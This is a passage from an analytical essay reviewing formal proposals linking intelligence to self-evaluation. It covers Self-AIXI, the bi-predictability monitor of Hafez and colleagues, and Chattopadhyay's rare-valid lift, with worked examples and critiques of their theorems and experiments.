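One of their environments rewards the agent for acting as it would have acted if all past rewards had been zero. This is hard for an ordinary learner, because it has to predict how a copy of itself with a different past would behave. The reality check makes this much easier. Once rewards have influenced the agent's actions, the altered history contains actions that the copy would not have taken, so the copy just repeats its first action. The agent then only has to repeat its own first action, which an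 ordinary learner soon discovers.

For a harder test, they combined this environment with CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The agent has two joysticks that move the cart in the same way. It loses reward if it uses a different joystick from the one it would have used had all earlier rewards been zero. A second version instead compares the agent's choice with that of a copy that learns at half the speed. They ran DQN and PPO for 10,000 episodes in each version, with and without the reality check, and repeated the experiment ten times. The check significantly improved both algorithms in both versions.

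These gains arise because the check changes what the simulated copy does, which makes the environment easier to learn. The agent does not use knowledge of itself to make better decisions, since Alexander and colleagues prove that on any history that really occurs, the modified agent chooses the same action as the original. They conjecture that the check helps intelligent agents that do not already reflect on themselves, at least in environments like these. But they acknowledge that whether it raises Υ_ext overall depends on the reference machine, because an environment could also simulate the agent in an impossible situation and punish it for freezing.

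### An agent that predicts its own policy

AIXI repeats its search through all possible futures at every step. The game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero save some of this effort by training a network to predict the moves that their own search selects. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an ideal agent, Self-AIXI, that replaces almost all of the search with predictions of its own actions.

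Self-AIXI has a mixture of environments ξ, like AIXI, and also a mixture of policies ζ. The second mixture predicts the agent's own next action, and policies that have predicted its past actions well gain weight. After a history h, the agent's choice is

π_S(h) = the action a with the highest Q(h, a)

Here Q(h, a) is the discounted reward that ξ predicts if the agent takes action a now and then behaves as ζ predicts. The agent therefore looks for only a one-step improvement on its predicted behaviour. Its choice becomes new data for ζ, so later predictions include the improvement and the agent can improve on them.

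For example, suppose an agent goes through one of two doors in every round. Behind the left door it gets a reward of 0.5 whatever it does. Behind the right door it chooses between button A, which gives a reward of 1, and button B, which gives 0. If ζ assigns probability 0.8 to the agent pressing A, the estimated value of the right door is 0.8, so the agent goes right. It then presses A, because A gives the higher reward. After a few rounds, ζ assigns A a probability of nearly 1, and the estimated value of the right door has risen to nearly 1 as well.

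Catt and colleagues' main theorem is that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI's expected reward from its current position approaches AIXI's expected reward from the same position, with both expectations taken under ξ. They restate this in terms of Legg-Hutter intelligence, where the gap between Self-AIXI's score and the highest possible score shrinks to zero.

The score in that statement differs slightly from the original Υ. It includes only rewards after the present history, and weights each environment by how plausible it is given that history. The original Υ includes rewards from the first step, and when rewards are discounted, the early ones have the most weight. If Self-AIXI needed a thousand steps to learn to predict its own actions, it could satisfy the theorem and still score well below AIXI on the original Υ.

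### When the self-prediction stays wrong

The theorem requires the true environment to be in the class that ξ covers and Self-AIXI's own policy to be in the class that ζ covers. The second condition is hard to meet because Self-AIXI is uncomputable, so a class of computable policies does not include it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* has since restated the agent for environments that machines with a reflective oracle can compute. The paper also suggests that Self-AIXI plans much as people do, since people plan without knowing which strategy they will eventually follow.

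A further assumption is that the agent is "sensible off-policy". This means that its predicted behaviour never falls much further short of the best possible behaviour after an action it avoids than after the actions it usually takes. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in exotic cases.

Self-evaluation can fail in a slightly changed version of the two-door example. Suppose ζ initially predicts that the agent would press A with probability 0.3. The right door then seems to be worth 0.3, so the agent goes left and gets 0.5. Because the agent never enters the right-hand room, ζ may never get evidence that it would press A there. AIXI would go right immediately because it plans to press A.

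Meulemans and colleagues studied agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on self-prediction after that. They proved that, for any number of steps, there is a computable environment and a reference machine for which such an agent never converges to the best long-term planner. Self-AIXI plans one step ahead, so it does not always converge to AIXI.

Kim and Lee also consider the original proof's assumptions unjustified, an objection they credit to Wyeth. They propose that Self-AIXI should occasionally act at random, and outline a proof, without those assumptions, that it would then perform near-optimally in the long run. In the example, a random step through the right door would let the agent press A, and a few such steps would correct its prediction. However, the agent must keep taking random actions, some of which may be harmful.

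Catt and colleagues prove two further conditional results. Self-AIXI's performance in the true environment approaches AIXI's if ξ also learns, from data generated by Self-AIXI's policy, to predict what would happen under AIXI's. Self-AIXI can learn to be optimal throughout a class of environments if some policy can, provided Self-AIXI's predicted behaviour performs as well as that policy. They have not yet found an interesting class that meets all the conditions of the second result.

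The theorems show at most that Self-AIXI matches AIXI, which has the highest Legg-Hutter score and learns no model of its own policy. Self-AIXI's claimed advantage is efficiency, and the evidence is a small experiment in which Catt and colleagues compared practical approximations of the two agents in five environments. The self-predicting one did better in three and equally well in the other two. These results suggest, as do MuZero's, that self-prediction can help a machine that lacks the compute for a full search.

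### Bi-predictability

Self-AIXI predicts its own actions, but it does not monitor whether its learning still works. Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, argue that an intelligent system must do this, and propose a quantity for it to monitor. Let S be what the agent observes, A its action and S′ the outcome. Bi-predictability is

P = MI(S, A; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

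The entropy H of a variable is the average number of bits needed to report its value. The mutual information MI is the number of bits that the observation and action together provide about the outcome. The denominator counts this shared information twice, once in the entropy of the observation and action and once in the entropy of the outcome, so P cannot exceed 1/2.

Suppose S and A are independent fair coin tosses. If the outcome records both, the mutual information is 2 bits and the entropies add up to 4 bits, so P is 1/2. If the outcome records only whether the coins match, the mutual information is 1 bit and the entropies add up to 3 bits, so P is 1/3.

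A second quantity, ΔH, shows where predictability is lost. It is the uncertainty about the outcome given the observation and action, minus the uncertainty about the observation and action given the outcome. When the outcome is only whether the coins match, the first uncertainty is 0 bits and the second is 1 bit, so ΔH is −1 bit.

Hafez and colleagues claim that agency necessarily lowers P, so that no agent can reach 1/2. Yet in the first coin example the action is free and affects the outcome, and P is exactly 1/2. Their definition of agency excludes this example because it requires a nonzero ΔH as well as choice and effect. A nonzero ΔH means some uncertainty remains in at least one direction, which by itself keeps P below 1/2. The lower ceiling for agents therefore follows from the definition.

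### What the monitor detected

Hafez and colleagues simulated a double pendulum 600 times as a baseline without any actions. P averaged about 0.47, close to the maximum, and ΔH was almost exactly zero. They then trained 21 agents to control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and froze their policies. For these agents, P was about 0.33 and ΔH was about −0.56.

Each test lasted 50 episodes, and from the 15th onwards the researchers introduced one of eight disturbances, such as a 10% increase in gravity, a push on the runner's body or slight noise in its sensors. A monitor beside the agent computed P, ΔH and the two uncertainties that make up ΔH, and raised an alarm if any of them moved more than three standard deviations from its earlier average. Over 168 trials it detected 89% of the disturbances, while the same rule applied to the reward detected 44%. The median detection delay was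 42 measurement windows for the monitor and 184 for the reward.

The comparison favours the monitor, which has four signals that can cross the threshold while the reward has only one. The results also do not include a false alarm rate. A normally distributed signal strays three standard deviations from its average about once in 370 windows, so even an undisturbed signal should cross the threshold about twice in the roughly 700 windows after the start of each disturbance. The difference in speed is more convincing, because each of the four signals alone was also faster than the reward, with median delays between 67 and 75 windows. Hafez and colleagues write that they excluded five agents with unstable baselines from the detection analysis, but this does not match their total of 168 trials, which is eight for each of the 21 agents.

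In the language-model experiment, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, converse for a total of 4,574 turns with versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini that acted as its teachers. S was the conversation so far, A was Llama's reply and S′ was the teacher's next message. The researchers computed the entropies from token frequencies. They interrupted some conversations with contradictions, changes of topic or irrelevant remarks, and P and ΔH registered every interruption.

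P was significantly correlated with a standard measure of textual similarity in 29 of 34 test conditions, but with another model's ratings of answer quality in only 15. P can therefore show that a conversation has changed course, but is an unreliable measure of answer quality.

### Agency without intelligence

Hafez and colleagues require an intelligent system to learn, monitor its own P, and adapt by changing what it can observe, do and bring about. They conclude that current AI systems learn and have agency but are not intelligent, because they do not monitor their own P or adapt in this way.

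The experiments contribute almost nothing to the conclusion about self-monitoring. In their tables, the researchers count a system as self-monitoring only if it computes P, a quantity they introduced, from its own stream of observations, actions and outcomes. Each system fails because it contains no such computation, which its designers had not built in. The researchers also computed P from outside, without examining the networks, so they could not have found any other form of self-monitoring.

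Nobody has shown that people meet the same criterion for intelligence. Hafez and colleagues' biological precedent is the thalamus, a part of the brain that receives copies of sensory signals and motor commands. They do not claim that the thalamus computes P.

They also describe self-monitoring more loosely, as checking whether one's predictions still work when conditions change. Under this description, which systems qualify is an empirical question, and it is doubtful that none do. The agents that Lewandowski and colleagues tested for interactivity already adjust their policy according to how much their predictor gains from further learning. Coding agents that rewrite their own tools, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, also adapt to some degree.

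The strict criterion is also too easy to satisfy. An engineer could attach the monitor to a frozen HalfCheetah policy and feed it the agent's data. The combined system would meet the criterion by computing its own P, but it would behave exactly as before. Hafez and colleagues also intend the monitor to intervene by damping the agent's actions or filtering its observations, but they did not test this. Their results support P as a possible early warning for engineers, but provide no evidence that an agent performs better when it monitors P itself.

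### Rare-valid lift

Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence by its effect on the probabilities of future events. An evaluator first chooses a passive baseline, which gives the probability of each possible future without the system's influence. The evaluator then selects a set of futures that are rare under the baseline but valid, which may mean physically possible, grammatical or functional, depending on the domain. If the baseline probability of the set is δ and the system raises it to p, then

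rare-valid lift = (p − δ) / δ

If an event's probability rises from a passive value of 0.001 to 0.2, its lift is 199. The validity requirement keeps noise from scoring highly. For example, a program that types random letters produces improbable text, but almost none of it is valid.

Chattopadhyay holds that an intelligent system has a model of the world with itself inside it, and uses this model to simulate futures in which its own actions play a part. The main theorem is meant to show that high lift is impossible without such self-simulation. It uses a quantity called fidelity, Φ, which is the share of the rare valid set, measured by baseline probability, that the simulation identifies as futures the system could aim for. The theorem assumes that the system can multiply the probability of an identified future by at most α, and that it does not increase the probability of any future it has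 missed. It follows that

lift ≤ (α − 1) · Φ

If α is 101, a lift of 50 requires a fidelity of at least 0.5. For example, suppose the rare valid set has a baseline probability of 0.001 and the simulation identifies half of it. The probability of that half can rise from 0.0005 to at most 0.0505, while the probability of the missed half stays at 0.0005 or less. The total is at most 0.051, which is 51 times the baseline, or a lift of 50.

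Conversely, a second theorem shows that if fidelity is close to 1 and the simulation contains a policy that makes every identified future at least α times as likely, the lift is close to α − 1 or higher. Fidelity alone is not enough, because a system may identify the right futures but be unable to bring them about.

### The cap on missed futures

The first theorem depends on the assumption that missed futures do not become more likely. If their probability could rise by a factor of up to β, the same calculation would give

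lift ≤ (α − 1) · Φ + (β − 1) · (1 − Φ)

If α and β both equal 101, a system with zero fidelity could have a lift of 100. The theorem therefore rules out lift without simulation largely because of its assumption that a system cannot promote futures it has not identified.

Simple devices do this routinely. A thermostat makes a house far more likely to stay at 20 degrees through a cold night, without simulating the house or itself. In the earlier two-bit world, a shield raises the probability that the heart lasts ten steps from 1/1024 to 11/1024, a lift of 10, even though two bits are too few to hold a simulation.

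Chattopadhyay gives narrow controllers with fixed feedback a lift of 1 to 99, where 99 corresponds to an amplification of 100. By the theorem, a controller at the top of this range would need perfect fidelity. If a thermostat counts as having identified the right futures, identifying them does not require self-simulation. If it doesn't, the cap is false for thermostats and the theorem does not apply to them.

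Even with the cap, the theorem does not show that a system needs an accurate model of the world. It measures both lift and fidelity inside the system's own simulation. Fidelity compares the futures the system aims for with the rare valid futures as the system represents them. Someone who firmly believes that a dance brings rain may have perfect fidelity in this sense, and in their simulation the dance may make rain very likely. Chattopadhyay calls the simulated lift "intelligence potential" and distinguishes it from the lift a system actually achieves, but the necessity theorem is about the simulated lift.

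The proof also doesn't require the system to simulate itself. It requires only a set of identified futures, which the system could equally well have copied from a book. The idea that the simulation must include the system rests on a separate argument that a general enough model of a system's surroundings has to include the system.

### Choosing the baseline and the valid set

A system that brings about an event with probability 0.2 has a lift of 199 if the event's passive probability was 0.001, and a lift of 1 if it was 0.1. The highest possible lift is (1 − δ)/δ, where δ is the passive probability, so an evaluator can raise the maximum by choosing a rarer target. Chattopadhyay accepts that a score has meaning only relative to the chosen baseline, validity criterion and level of detail, and regards these choices as conditions of measurement. This reply has some merit, since the 2012 measure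 similarly depends on the evaluator's world model and utility function.

Chattopadhyay ranks passive matter, controllers, GPT-5, expert human writers and Maxwell's demon (an imaginary being that sorts gas molecules by speed) on a single scale. This scale is harder to defend because the baselines and valid sets differ between kinds of system, so a larger number may only mean that the evaluator chose a rarer target.

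The figure for human writers depends heavily on such choices. Chattopadhyay takes an estimate of 5 × 10²¹ interpretable English sentences and assumes that 10⁷ of them are exemplary, based on 2,000 great works with 5,000 sentences each. A baseline that picks sentences at random would produce an exemplary one with probability 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Chattopadhyay also assumes that an expert who sets out to write an exemplary sentence almost always succeeds, which gives a lift of about 5 × 10¹⁴. A tape recorder that always played the same line of Shakespeare would get the same score. The lift is the ratio of the two estimated counts and includes no measurement of how well anyone writes.

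The formula implies that GPT-5's sentences are exemplary an eighth as often as a human expert's. Chattopadhyay estimated the entropy of 197 long texts by GPT-5 at 0.74 bits per character, and that of 4,341 books from Project Gutenberg at 0.77. Over a sentence of 100 characters, the difference is 3 bits, or a factor of eight. But the difference of 0.03 is small compared with the standard deviations within the two groups, which are 0.08 and 0.12. Entropy also doesn't measure quality. Random letters and spaces have about 4.75 bits per character, so the formula implies that they are exemplary about 2³⁹⁸ times as often as an expert's sentences, which is impossible for a probability.

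Chattopadhyay warns that text with higher entropy can be less valid, and presents the numbers as rough estimates. These estimates calibrate the scale but do not test whether people or language models simulate themselves.

### Helpful, necessary or true by definition

The four proposals make three claims about self-evaluation, and each needs a different kind of evidence. One claim is that self-evaluation helps an agent score well, which researchers can test by comparing the same agent with and without it. The experiments on Self-AIXI come closest to this comparison, and they support the claim for agents that cannot plan everything. The reality check also raised scores, but by changing how the environment responded to the agent.

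The much stronger claim that no agent can score well without self-evaluation cannot be strictly true for a measure that depends only on behaviour. Υ_ext depends only on the policy, so a table that stored all of a self-reflective agent's answers, including its answers to impossible histories, would get the same score until its entries ran out. It may still be true that no short program with limited time can do well in many extended environments unless it works out what it would do itself. This weaker claim would be a result about bounded optimality, and none of the four proposals proves it.

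The last claim is that self-evaluation is part of what intelligence means. No experiment can refute a definition, so the question is whether the definition is useful. Hafez and colleagues' definition draws attention to an ability that engineers may well want. But it also makes "intelligent systems monitor themselves" true by definition, so testing whether monitoring makes a system more capable requires a measure of capability that does not already include monitoring.

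Enactivists, who explain the mind through how a living body keeps itself alive, have a different objection, which is that a reinforcement learner may assess its own performance, but someone else chose the reward it uses to do so. A bacterium that stops finding food dies, and this is a failure for the bacterium whether or not anyone has defined a score. In Hafez and colleagues' monitor, the researchers set the alarm threshold, and in Chattopadhyay's measure the evaluator decides which futures are valid.

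Embedding an agent in its world answers only part of this objection. The world can then destroy the agent, as it can destroy a bacterium, but under the 2012 measure the evaluator's utility function still determines whether its destruction counts as a failure.
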